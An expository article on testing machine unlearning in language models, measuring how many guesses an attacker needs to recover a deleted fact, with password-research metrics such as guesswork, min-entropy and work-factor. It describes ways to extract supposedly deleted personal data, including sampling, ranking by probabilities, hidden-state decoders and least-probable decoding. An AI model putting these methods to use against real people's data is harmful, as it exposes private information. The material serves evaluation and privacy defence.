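# Measuring leakage of deleted facts by how many guesses an attacker needs

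## What does it mean to delete a fact from a language model, and how is deletion tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen information, such as a person's address or the text of a copyrighted book. Much of the demand for it comes from legal requirements. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and language models memorise some of the text they are trained on. Deletion is harder to check in a language model than in a database, where an administrator can confirm that a row is gone. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights a little at a time, and nobody can tell simply by reading those weights whether the model still holds a particular phone number.

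Testers mostly judge a deletion by what the model produces. The usual test is to ask the model for the deleted fact, typically once, and record whether it gives the fact. Another test, adapted from research on passwords, is to count how many guesses an attacker who has the model would need to reach the fact. The two tests can give very different results because of how a model arrives at an answer.

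### From probabilities to an answer

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44 percent, "the" 33, "your" 15 and "that" 8. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

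Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". This is convenient for a tester because the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people seldom use greedy decoding with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The common alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" turns up about one time in three.

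Two settings control how often sampling picks less likely tokens. Temperature makes each token's probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the model's raw score for the token and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44 to 59 percent, and at 0.1 it reaches 95 percent, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other setting, top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With p at 0.7, only "all" and "the" remain in the example, with 57 and 43 percent. "Your" can then never appear, however many times the model is sampled, although the model's own probability for it has not changed. The same can happen to a fact that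 falls below the cut-off.

### Retraining, unlearning and editing

The cleanest way to delete a fact is to train the model again from scratch without the unwanted data. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, judge that it takes too much computation to be practical, especially when deletion requests keep arriving, but it still defines the goal for less demanding methods. Because training involves chance, even two retrained models will differ a little. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore define exact unlearning as a match between the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure could produce and the distribution that retraining could produce. They add that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not meet the definition, since two models may answer every tested question identically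 and still differ on an untested one.

In small experiments, researchers can retrain the model without the deleted data and use the result as a reference model, which shows what an attacker could have guessed anyway. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked several models which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer, from a news article, is 669. The reference model was not trained on the article, yet 669 appeared among 64 sampled answers, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess. Without the reference model, a tester who saw an unlearned model produce 669 would conclude that the deletion had failed.

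Practical unlearning methods adjust a model that has already been trained. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the correct next token less probable in the data to be removed. Refinements of gradient ascent add a second objective to preserve the model's other knowledge. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to the relevant questions.

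Researchers developed model editing to correct outdated or false facts, so an edit redirects a prompt to a new answer and does not in itself remove the old one. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested editing as a way to delete facts. For a question about a fictional author's best-known book, they set the new answer to the word "dummy", to a false title, or to an evasive reply that offers *Pride and Prejudice* instead. In their tests, the editing method that best combined forgetting with general ability puts examples of the new answer into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without those examples.

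In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) want facts to be deleted from the weights because a model that has only learned to decline a question may still contain the answer. They doubt that such a model would satisfy a legal demand for erasure. Xu and colleagues stress that changing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either, because a method can alter them and still only suppress the output.

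### The yes-or-no test

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes and then criticises the standard test for memorised text. The tester splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part, decodes greedily, and checks whether the output matches the second part token for token. To test for a fact, the tester asks a question and compares the greedy reply with the true answer. Both tests give a yes or no from a single attempt. They take little compute, and anyone can repeat them exactly.

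Two benchmarks supply much of the material for such tests. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains models on facts about 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each, all generated by the language model GPT-4. Because the authors are invented, the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere. An unlearning method must then remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and preserve what it learned about the rest.

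Lee and colleagues use real text in MUSE, from BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. They score an unlearned model on six criteria, including whether it reproduces passages, whether it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that it trained on them.

Both benchmarks score a reply by how much its wording overlaps with the true answer. This is finer than a yes or no, but it still describes only one reply. TOFU also has other measures, including one that compares the probability of a true answer with the probabilities of false ones. Maini and colleagues looked at probabilities because a model may begin to answer wrongly under greedy decoding while giving the true answer the same probability as before, which they call an "illusion of forgetting". Reisizadeh and colleagues report that evaluation on the common benchmarks has still remained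 almost exclusively greedy. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) object in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that a model defines a distribution over whole answers, and a greedy reply is a point estimate of it.

A single token can change the test result, as an example from Hayes and colleagues shows. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a text and checked whether it would produce the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. The true token at the next position ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output drifted away from the original text. The test result is therefore "no". Yet with the true token in that position, every later token of the true text ranked first. Under one ordinary sampling setting, the model reproduces all 50 tokens 16.2 percent of the time.

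### One code, two models

Suppose a developer deletes the same four-digit code from two models. A tester then asks each model for the code, using greedy decoding, and both deletions pass the test because each model gives a wrong code.

If we rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability each model gives them, the true code comes second on Model A's list and 5,000th on Model B's. An attacker working down Model A's list finds the code on the second try. Using Model B's list is about as slow as trying codes in random order, which takes 5,000 tries on average. The yes-or-no test gives the same result for both models because it uses only the top of each list.

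The guess number is how many guesses an attacker needs to reach the true answer. It is 2 for Model A and 5,000 for Model B. One secret is weak evidence, because a code can land near the top or in the middle of the list by luck. Testers therefore need many secrets and a summary of the results, such as guessing entropy, which is the average number of guesses needed when candidates are tried from most to least likely.

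Whether an attacker can draw up the list depends on their access to the model. Patil and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and receive randomly sampled outputs. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and so can compute the probability of any answer and inspect the model's hidden states, which are the intermediate results of its computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes an intermediate level, grey-box access, in which the attacker sees the sampling probabilities but not the weights. Those probabilities may be all the attacker needs if the deleted fact is a code of known format.

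A model's hidden states can contain information that its output probabilities don't show. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders to read deleted answers from a model's internal layers, with tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The paper concluded that current deletion methods mostly stop the output stage from responding to the information without removing it.

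Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested a case close to the four-digit example. They trained models on invented people's postcodes, birth years, blood types and social insurance numbers, then applied common unlearning methods. When prompted directly for a deleted postcode, some of the resulting models produced only nonsense. But gradient ascent works by lowering the probability of the true answer, and it can lower it too far. The researchers recovered most of those postcodes by allowing only letters and digits in their proper places and picking the *least* probable character at each step. The same method did no better than chance on a reference model.

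A low probability therefore doesn't make the deleted answer safe. An attacker who suspects that the deletion method pushed the answer down the model's ranking can start from the bottom, and would find a code ranked 9,999th out of 10,000 on the second guess. The number of guesses needed depends on the order in which the attacker tries the candidates, which may differ from the model's ranking.

### Queries and guesses

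An attacker with black-box access cannot see the list of candidates and has to build it by asking the model. Each request to the model is a query, which may return a new candidate or repeat an old one. A guess is a candidate that the attacker tries out or acts on, for example by typing a code into a cash machine. Queries and guesses are easy to confuse because both are attempts, and confusing them can give very misleading results.

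Suppose Model A puts 99 percent of its probability on one wrong code and 0.1 percent on the true code, and spreads the rest over all the others. The true code then takes 1,000 queries to appear on average. The average is the same for Model C, which spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 codes, including the true one. But an attacker who sends 1,000 queries to Model A gets only about ten different codes to try, because nearly all the replies are the same wrong one. The same number of queries to Model C produces more than 600 different codes, with little to show which is the true one. If the attacker can see Model A's probabilities, two guesses are enough, because the true code ranks second.

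Whoever hosts the model can restrict queries, and Hayes and colleagues suggest rate limits for this purpose. The number of guesses depends on the outside world, particularly on verification, meaning any way for the attacker to find out whether a guess is right. Patil and colleagues compare guesses that can be verified to password attempts. They also describe attackers who need no verification, such as someone who harasses a person by writing to every email address on a short list. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can run as many queries as the hardware allows without any host noticing, but a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong codes still allows only three guesses.

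## How is the difficulty of guessing a secret measured?

Every measure of guessing difficulty starts from a list of possible answers and the probability that each one is right. The most likely answer has probability p₁, the next has p₂, and so on for all N answers. The attacker tries one answer at a time and learns after each try whether it was right. Trying the answers from most to least likely takes the fewest tries on average, because putting a less likely answer ahead of a more likely one raises that average.

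*The science of guessing*, Bonneau's study of almost 70 million passwords, assumes an attacker who knows the whole list of possible passwords and the probability of each. Real attackers know less, so on average they do no better than the formulas predict.

Two invented distributions, unrelated to Models A and B above, show how much the choice of measure matters. In distribution A, one answer has a 50 percent probability, and 999 others share the rest equally, at about 0.05 percent each. In distribution B, 501 answers are equally likely, at about 0.2 percent each.

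### Entropy

Claude Shannon introduced the best-known measure of uncertainty in 1948. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random four-digit code has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the answer, provided that each question may be about any group of answers. "Is the code below 5000?" is such a question, and it halves the possibilities. Thirteen or fourteen questions of this kind identify any four-digit code.

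A cash machine checks only one code per try, so an attacker can't ask about many codes at once and needs about 5,000 tries on average. Bonneau writes that Shannon entropy has no direct correlation with difficulty for an attacker who has to try answers one by one.

Min-entropy uses only the most likely answer:

H∞ = −log₂ p₁

Min-entropy measures how well a secret is protected against an attacker who makes only one guess. Distribution A has a min-entropy of 1 bit, and distribution B has 8.97 bits. Their Shannon entropies are much closer, at 5.98 and 8.97 bits. The two measures are equal when all answers are equally likely, as in B.

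Both belong to a family that Alfréd Rényi defined in 1961, with one adjustable number a:

Hₐ = log₂(Σ pᵢᵃ) / (1 − a)

As a approaches 1, the formula becomes Shannon entropy, and as a grows without limit, it becomes min-entropy. Small values of a give more weight to unlikely answers. At a = 0, the probabilities drop out and the formula equals log₂ N, the size of the list in bits.

### The average number of guesses

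An answer in position i on the list takes i guesses to reach. Weighting each position by its probability gives the guessing entropy, or guesswork:

G = Σ i·pᵢ

The result is measured in guesses, not bits, despite the word "entropy". Pliam (2000), in *Guesswork and Variation Distance as Measures of Cipher Security*, avoids the name "guessing entropy" because it might cause confusion. He also notes that G is at most (N + 1)/2 for a list of N answers, and reaches this maximum only when all the answers are equally likely.

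For distribution B, G is 502/2 = 251. For distribution A, half of all secrets take one guess. The other half lie anywhere from position 2 to 1,000 and take 501 guesses on average. So G is ½ × 1 + ½ × 501, which is also 251. But a single guess succeeds 50 percent of the time against A and 0.2 percent of the time against B.

Pliam relates guesswork to how unevenly the probability is spread. He measures unevenness by the variation distance d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's probability and 1/N. He proves that G falls short of its maximum by at least Nd/2 guesses and at most Nd. Distributions A and B can both be written as lists of 1,000 answers, if 499 of the answers in B have probability zero. Both then have a variation distance of 0.499 and fall short of the maximum of 500.5 by 249.5 guesses. Two distributions can therefore have the same variation distance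 and take the same number of guesses on average, even though the chance that the first guess succeeds differs about 250-fold.

Pliam concedes that guesswork does not predict how well practical attacks perform, but defends it as a limit on them, because if even the best possible attack on a cipher takes too much work, no practical attack can succeed. That argument holds for cipher keys whose distribution is close to uniform, but not for very uneven distributions. If the second half of the probability in A were spread over a trillion answers instead of 999, the average would rise to about 250 billion guesses, but the first guess would still succeed half the time.

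### Success within a limit

An attacker rarely has to find every secret. Bonneau gives the example of an attacker who needs to break into only some of many accounts, and so tries the most likely password on every account, then the second most likely, and gives up on the accounts that remain. Against 1,000 secrets drawn from distribution A, this method finds about 500 with 1,000 guesses, while finding all of them would take about 251,000. In real password data, a few random-looking strings that no attacker would bother to pursue can make the average number of guesses enormous.

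Success within k guesses describes such attacks better. It is the sum of the k highest probabilities:

λ(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The guessing curve plots λ(k) against k. For A, the curve starts at 50 percent and climbs slowly, while for B it climbs steadily from almost nothing. The curves meet at 334 guesses, where both have reached two thirds. Beyond that point B is easier to guess, and by 501 guesses the attacker has guessed every secret from B but only three quarters of those from A. The average number of guesses equals the area above the curve, which is the sum of 1 − λ(k) over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The two areas are equal, so G is the same for both distributions.

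The same curve can be read in the other direction, starting from a share of secrets α that the attacker wants to find. The α-work-factor is the smallest number of guesses per secret that achieves it:

μ(α) = the smallest k for which λ(k) ≥ α

For half the secrets, the work-factor is 1 in distribution A and 251 in B. For 90 percent, it is 801 in A and 451 in B.

The work-factor overstates the attacker's labour somewhat, because an attacker who finds a secret early can stop. Bonneau's α-guesswork allows for this. With μ short for μ(α), it is

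G(α) = (1 − λ(μ))·μ + Σ i·pᵢ, summed from i = 1 to μ

The sum covers the secrets that the attacker finds, each of which takes as many guesses as its position on the list. The term before it covers the rest, for which the attacker makes all μ guesses without success. When α is 1, the formula gives the ordinary guesswork G.

| Measure | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 5.98 bits | 8.97 bits |
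| Min-entropy | 1 bit | 8.97 bits |
| Guessing entropy G | 251 | 251 |
| Success within 1 guess | 50% | 0.2% |
| Success within 10 guesses | 50.5% | 2.0% |
| Success within 501 guesses | 75% | 100% |
| Work-factor for half the secrets | 1 | 251 |
| Work-factor for 90% of secrets | 801 | 451 |
| α-guesswork for half the secrets | 1 | 188 |
| α-guesswork for 90% of secrets | 241 | 248 |

When the attacker wants 90 percent of the secrets, α-guesswork is already close to the plain average and barely reflects the large difference at the start of the list.

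When a system limits the number of attempts, that limit is the natural choice for k. Bonneau found no standard limit. Usability studies recommended ten attempts, American federal guidelines recommended three, and some systems set no limit. He regards ten as a reasonable benchmark for an attacker who must log in to a live system. For an attacker limited only by time and computing power, he suggests using the work-factor or α-guesswork for half the secrets, though he prefers the whole curve.

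### Conversion to bits

Success rates, work-factors and averages are hard to compare directly because they have different units. Bonneau converts each into an effective key length by asking how many equally likely answers would give an attacker the same result. Against N equally likely answers, k guesses succeed with probability k/N. A success rate of λ(k) is therefore what an attacker would get against k/λ(k) equally likely answers, and the effective key length is

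log₂(k / λ(k)) bits

Ten guesses against distribution A succeed 50.5 percent of the time. Ten guesses against about 20 equally likely answers would succeed about as often, so A offers 4.3 bits against this attacker. It offers 1 bit against an attacker with one guess and 9.97 bits against one who tries all 1,000 answers. B offers 8.97 bits however many guesses the attacker gets. A uniform distribution gives a flat line on such a plot, and a rising line means the attacker gains by targeting only the easy secrets.

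The work-factor converts in the same way, with μ(α) in place of k. For α-guesswork the formula is longer, since it has to allow for early stopping:

log₂(2·G(α)/λ(μ) − 1) − log₂(2 − λ(μ))

For α = 1 this reduces to log₂(2G − 1), which gives 8.97 bits for both A and B. Bonneau shows that for shares up to one half, work-factor and α-guesswork never differ by more than one bit, so a tester can use the simpler of the two. All the converted measures lie between min-entropy and log₂ N, so min-entropy is the cautious choice for a tester who must pick one number, although it ignores every value except the most likely one.

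### What entropy can predict about guessing

Shannon entropy is often easier to calculate than any guess count, so several researchers have asked how much it reveals about guessing. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that a high entropy guarantees a high average. Whenever H is at least 2 bits,

G ≥ ¼·2ᴴ + 1

The proof starts with a fixed average number of guesses, G. The distribution with the most entropy for that average is the geometric distribution, in which each answer is less likely than the one before it by a constant factor. Massey calculated that its entropy is at most log₂(G − 1) + 2. This limit therefore holds for every distribution with the same average, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound. The bound is 126 guesses for distribution B, about half the true average of 251, and only 17 for A.

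There is no corresponding upper limit. Massey showed this with a family of distributions that all have the same average number of guesses. For an average of 251, the top answer in a list of L answers, with L above 501, has a probability of 1 − 500/L, and the others share the rest equally. L = 1,000 gives distribution A, and L = 501 would give B. With L at one million, the top answer has a probability of 99.95 percent and the entropy is 0.016 bits, yet the guessing entropy is still 251 guesses, the same as for 501 equally likely answers.

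The kind of entropy that does track the average is the Rényi entropy with a = ½, as Erdal Arikan proved in 1996. Glaser (2025), in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen*, notes that the result holds for any finite list. Raising 2 to the power of this entropy gives (Σ√pᵢ)², and Arikan's bounds for the average are

(Σ√pᵢ)² / (1 + ln N) ≤ G ≤ (Σ√pᵢ)²

Taking square roots gives small probabilities more weight, which suits a measure that depends so heavily on the least likely answers. Boztas (1997), in *Comments on "An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding"*, improved the upper bound by a factor of about two, to ½(Σ√pᵢ)² + ½. This follows from multiplying out the square, which gives the sum of all the probabilities, 1, plus twice the sum of √(pᵢpⱼ) over all pairs of answers. In each pair, that square root is at least as large as the smaller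 probability. The answer in position j is the less likely one in j − 1 pairs, so the square is at least 1 + 2(G − 1). For distribution A, Arikan's bounds are 67 and 532, and the improved upper bound is 266. For B, the improved bound is exactly 251.

These results are about averages. Pliam was interested in the work-factor, and in *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (1998) he challenged the common belief that entropy indicates how much work an attack takes. In 2000, Glaser reports, he proved that Shannon entropy alone sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the work-factor for any share of secrets short of all of them. Simple examples show why:

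- Give one answer a probability of one half and spread the rest over 2²⁰⁰ others. The entropy is 101 bits, as if the secret were a strong cryptographic key, but one guess finds half of all secrets.
- Give one answer 89 percent and spread the rest over 2¹⁰⁰ others. The entropy is only 11.5 bits, but an attacker who wants 90 percent of the secrets needs more than 2⁹⁶ guesses for each.

Bonneau extends the negative result to guesswork. He shows that for any share of secrets below 100 percent, the work-factor can be any number of bits smaller than the average would suggest. The work-factors for two different shares can also be arbitrarily far apart, so a tester who reports only the work-factor for half the secrets does not show how easily an attacker can find the first tenth.

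Entropy is a better guide to guessing difficulty when a secret is long and made up of many random parts. Christiansen and Duffy (2012), in *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy*, proved that as such secrets get longer, Shannon entropy gives the average *logarithm* of the number of guesses. The average number itself still follows Rényi entropy, because a few very large guess numbers dominate it, and taking logarithms reduces their influence. Glaser also found an approximation for the work-factor, which needs both the entropy and the variance of −log₂ p, a measure of how unequal the probabilities are. However, a deleted birth year or postcode is a single short fact, so these approximations are of little help with it.

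Engineers use these theorems to evaluate side-channel attacks, which recover a cryptographic key from physical traces of a device, such as its power consumption. Such an attack typically ends with a ranking of possible keys, and Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021) describe guessing entropy as a key metric for it. Nobody can list and rank all the candidates for a long key, but the entropies of its independent parts add up. The paper therefore derives the best possible inequalities of Massey's type, which turn an entropy that evaluators can compute into a lower bound on the average number of guesses. An evaluator who needs to know how often the attack finds the key within a few tries must also measure the success rate, for the reason that separates A from B.

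### The dispute over measuring leaks

Researchers in quantitative information flow, who study how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input, had to choose among the same measures. An unlearned model poses a similar problem, since its answers are visible and the deleted fact is the secret. By the late 2000s, most of the field used Shannon entropy to measure leakage as the uncertainty about the secret before the output appears minus the uncertainty afterwards. Some studies also calculated guessing entropy and work-factors.

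Geoffrey Smith challenged this consensus in a 2009 paper. Aarhus University's lecture slides, *Quantitative security* (2025), reproduce its central pages. He objected that an attacker may have a good chance of guessing the secret on the first try even when the expected number of guesses is huge. He illustrated this with two programs whose secret is a random 64-bit number. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and the digit 1 otherwise. The nine-bit program always prints the last nine bits.

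The all-or-nothing program gives away the complete secret one time in eight, while a single guess after the nine-bit program succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁵. Shannon entropy still makes the nine-bit program look slightly worse, since by that measure it leaks 9 bits and the all-or-nothing program leaks 8.2.

Smith proposed measuring the threat directly by the secret's vulnerability V, which is the probability of its most likely value and therefore the chance that the best single guess is right. After the program has run, V is the average of that chance over the possible outputs. Min-entropy is vulnerability converted to bits. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the nine-bit program still leaks 9.

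Smith justified considering only one guess by noting that m guesses succeed with a probability of at most m × V. If an attacker is likely to succeed within a practical number of guesses, a single guess must therefore already have a noticeable chance. This is a good reason to trust a very low vulnerability. The bound is less useful when V is high. For distribution A, it puts the chance of success in two guesses at no more than 100 percent, when the true figure is barely above 50 percent.

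Smith described a third program that his measure cannot distinguish from the all-or-nothing program. It prints all but the last three bits of the secret. Both programs leak 61 bits, and a single guess is right one time in eight. With eight guesses, an attacker is certain to find the secret if the third program was run, but the chance stays close to one in eight for the all-or-nothing program. Distinguishing the two therefore requires measuring the chance of success within several guesses.

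The comparison between the all-or-nothing and nine-bit programs also depends on assuming that every input is equally likely. If all inputs were multiples of 8, the all-or-nothing program would reveal every one of them, and Shannon entropy would also rank it as the worse program. The measures therefore agree in some cases, but a tester who relies on entropy cannot know in advance whether they will.

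Later work made the attacker's aim part of the measure. A gain function g(w, x) states how much an attacker gains from taking action w when the secret is x. The g-vulnerability is the largest expected gain that any action offers:

V_g = the maximum over w of Σ p(x)·g(w, x)

g-vulnerability equals Smith's vulnerability when an action is a single guess and the gain is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. When an action is a list of k guesses and the gain is 1 if the secret is on the list and 0 otherwise, it equals the probability of success within k guesses. Other gain functions can give partial credit for the right street with the wrong house number, or penalize a wrong guess that sets off an alarm. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) studies g-vulnerability and related measures through the general rules, or axioms, that such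 measures should obey. Because g-vulnerability is so general, someone must decide what the attacker wants before computing it. For deleted personal facts, k guesses with equal credit for each right answer is a simple choice that testers can defend.

### Single facts and confident models

All these measures describe a distribution, but a deletion request usually concerns one fact, whose guess number may be far from the average. In distribution A, the average is 251, but half the secrets have a guess number of 1 and the others are spread evenly from 2 to 1,000.

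For the same reason, Bonneau objects to calling a single password's strength its "entropy". The corresponding quantity for one answer is its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the answer's probability. Surprisal sets an upper limit on the guess number but no lower limit. At most 1/p answers can have a probability of p or more, so an answer with a probability of 1 percent is always among the top 100. Model A in the previous section gave the true code a probability of only 0.1 percent, which guarantees a place in the top 1,000, but the code was second.

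Another mistake is to treat the entropy of a language model's output as the attacker's difficulty. In the formulas above, pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is *right*, whereas a model's output probability is how likely the model is to *produce* that candidate, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong candidate. Researchers in information flow have dealt with a similar problem, in which attackers have mistaken beliefs about a secret. Michael Clarkson, Andrew Myers and Fred Schneider included such beliefs in their account of leakage, and *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, by Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, combined this approach with Smith's vulnerability.

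Model A shows how weakly the entropy of a model's output can be related to the number of guesses an attacker needs. Its output has an entropy of only 0.2 bits because it put nearly all its probability on one wrong code. If the true code's probability were exchanged with that of any code ranked below it, the entropy would stay the same, but the true code would become one of many equally ranked candidates. An attacker who follows the model's ranking would then need about 5,000 guesses on average instead of two. Model C gives 1,000 codes equal probability, so its output has an entropy of almost 10 bits, yet an attacker needs only about 500 guesses.

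To apply the formulas to a model, a tester therefore has to measure how often the model's candidates are correct, using many secrets whose true values the tester knows. If the model gives its top candidate a probability of 99 percent every time, and that candidate is correct for 3 secrets out of 100, the tester's estimate of p₁ is 0.03.

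## What has password research learned from counting guesses?

Measuring how often guesses are right requires many real secrets, and password researchers have had large sets of them since websites began to leak passwords. In 2009 an attacker broke into RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and later posted more than 32 million passwords online. Earlier studies were much smaller. Morris and Thompson's classic 1979 analysis covered about 3,000 passwords, and they recovered 84 percent of them with a dictionary and a list of all six-character strings.

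### The Yahoo study

Leaked files raise ethical questions and seldom contain anything about the users, so Bonneau collected his data with Yahoo's cooperation. For 48 hours in May 2011, a server in front of some of Yahoo's login machines processed the passwords of 69,301,337 people as they logged in. It combined each password with the same long random key and hashed the result, producing a string that can't practically be turned back into the input. Identical passwords gave identical strings, so the server could count how many people shared each one. The key was destroyed before the analysis began, because anyone who had it could have hashed a likely password such as 123456 and looked for a match.

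These counts are enough to calculate the measures of guessing difficulty. The probability of the top answer, p₁, is the share of users who have the most common password, whatever it is. Bonneau therefore didn't have to read any passwords or run cracking software to calculate how well a perfectly informed attacker would do.

The most common password belonged to 1.08 percent of users. Ten guesses per account would open about 1.8 percent of accounts, as many as if the passwords were random keys of 9.1 bits. For an attacker who wants half of all accounts, the equivalent is a random key of 21.6 bits. Bonneau sums this up as fewer than 10 bits of security against online guessing, in which the attacker submits each guess to the live service, and about 20 bits against offline guessing, in which the attacker has stolen the password file and checks guesses at home. Converted from bits back into guesses,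 his estimates give this curve:

| Passwords tried on each account | Share of Yahoo accounts opened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| about 55,000 | 25% |
| about 2.1 million | 50% |
| about 106 million | 75% |

The first guess opens more accounts than the next nine combined. Opening half of the accounts takes almost forty times as many guesses as opening a quarter.

The RockYou passwords gave much the same result, with 8.9 bits of security against ten guesses and 19.8 bits against an attacker trying to open half the accounts. So did about half a million passwords leaked from the game Battlefield Heroes. Within Yahoo, Bonneau compared users by age, language, gender and habits, and found no group whose passwords were hard to guess. In every group large enough to measure, ten guesses opened between about 0.5 and 5.5 percent of accounts.

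Users of Yahoo's shopping service, who had a payment card on file, avoided the most popular passwords, and ten guesses opened only about 0.7 percent of their accounts. But the work needed to open half of their accounts was the same as for everyone else. The same could happen with an unlearning method that pushes deleted facts out of the model's first few answers but leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. A tester who measured only success within ten guesses would see a large improvement, even though the work-factor for half the facts had not changed.

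### Why the average failed

Bonneau had two reasons for rejecting the average number of guesses. The first was that a handful of users can determine it. More than twenty people in the RockYou data appear to have used random 128-bit strings as passwords, and finding such a string takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. They are more than one in 2²¹ of RockYou's users, so they alone raise the average for the whole site above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, which is more than any attacker will ever make. The average would barely change if all the other users switched to 123456.

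The second reason was that nobody can estimate the average from a sample, because it depends most on the rarest passwords, which are the hardest to measure that way. Even in a sample of 69 million people, 42.5 percent had a password that nobody else in the data had, so the next user to log in would have had roughly a 42.5 percent chance of adding a new password to the list. The estimated average was still climbing when the collection stopped. To confirm that the odd strings in the RockYou file were random, a researcher would need a sample many times larger than 2¹²⁸.

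An attacker's success within a few guesses depends only on the most common passwords, which appear often even in small samples. If a password appears f times, the relative error in its estimated probability is about 1/√f. A sample of roughly 16,000 users was enough to estimate strength against a single guess to within about a tenth of a bit, and a modest sample was also enough for ten guesses.

The figures for half the accounts are less certain. They depend partly on passwords too rare to count reliably, so Bonneau handled those that appeared fewer than six times with a mathematical model that linguists had developed for rare words. A statistical test rejected the model as an exact description of the data, but when he applied it to only 500,000 users, the estimate was within one bit of the estimate from the full data. One bit is a factor of two in guesses, which is tolerable on a scale that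 runs from one guess to a hundred million.

### Word lists and rules of thumb

Before Bonneau, most researchers measured password strength by running an attack. Cracking software takes a list of words and varies them by rules, turning "john" into "J0HN" or "nhoj", and the researcher reports how many passwords it finds. The result depends on the list as much as on the passwords. Dell'Amico, Michiardi and Roudier showed this in 2010 by attacking passwords in several languages with word lists in different languages, and the attack's efficiency varied by two to three orders of magnitude. They also attacked a set of MySpace passwords that the security writer Bruce Schneier had analysed a few years earlier, and did a hundred times better because they had a better word list.

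Bonneau expected a similar effect at Yahoo but found a much smaller one. He took the 1,000 most popular passwords among speakers of one language and tried them on the accounts of people who spoke another. In the worst case, the Vietnamese list opened 2.1 percent of French speakers' accounts, while the French list opened 10 percent, or 4.8 times as many. The best local list never opened more than 2.2 times as many accounts as a single worldwide list. Some passwords, probably strings of digits, are popular everywhere.

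The two findings are compatible. Bonneau's lists were short and contained passwords real people used, whereas Dell'Amico and colleagues worked with large dictionaries of words. The order of guesses probably matters less for the first thousand than for the next hundred million, when an attacker has few popular passwords left to try. Both findings suggest that a tester's attack on an unlearned model may fail because the list of candidates is poor, and that a better attacker might need fewer guesses.

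An easier approach was to estimate strength by formula. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a rule that gave a password 4 bits for its first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that. A site that required capitals and non-alphabetic characters could add 6 bits, and one that checked passwords against a large dictionary could add up to 6 more. A nine-character password with the required mixture scored 4 + 14 + 1.5 + 6 = 25.5 bits. NIST then treated the score H as the length of a random key, so the attacker's chance of success was the number of guesses divided by 2ᴴ. At the lower of NIST's two security levels, which accepted a risk of 1 in 1,024, a site with such passwords could allow about 46,000 guesses.

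Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, checked the rule by attacking the RockYou passwords. They split the file into lists of a million passwords and trained and tested their attacks on separate lists. NIST's calculation holds only if the share of passwords found rises in proportion to the number of guesses, and it did not. Users also respond predictably to password requirements. If a site demands three digits, many people add "123" to their existing password, and Weir and colleagues note that a good cracking program will try that.

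The Yahoo data show roughly how large the error is. Some users had registered through a form that required at least six characters, which the rule scores at 14 bits. Ten guesses on each account should then open 0.06 percent of these users' accounts, but they would open about 2 percent, roughly thirty times as many.

NIST has since changed its standard, which now forbids sites from requiring particular kinds of characters and makes them reject any password on a list of common ones. The list should be long enough to block the passwords an attacker is likely to try before running out of attempts, so the standard now focuses on the start of the guessing curve.

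### Online and offline attacks

The number of guesses an attacker gets depends mainly on who checks them. In an online attack, the service checks them and can refuse to accept more, though many services did not do so in 2010. Weir and colleagues cite a survey in which most of the websites examined, including eBay and Amazon, did not limit the rate of guessing.

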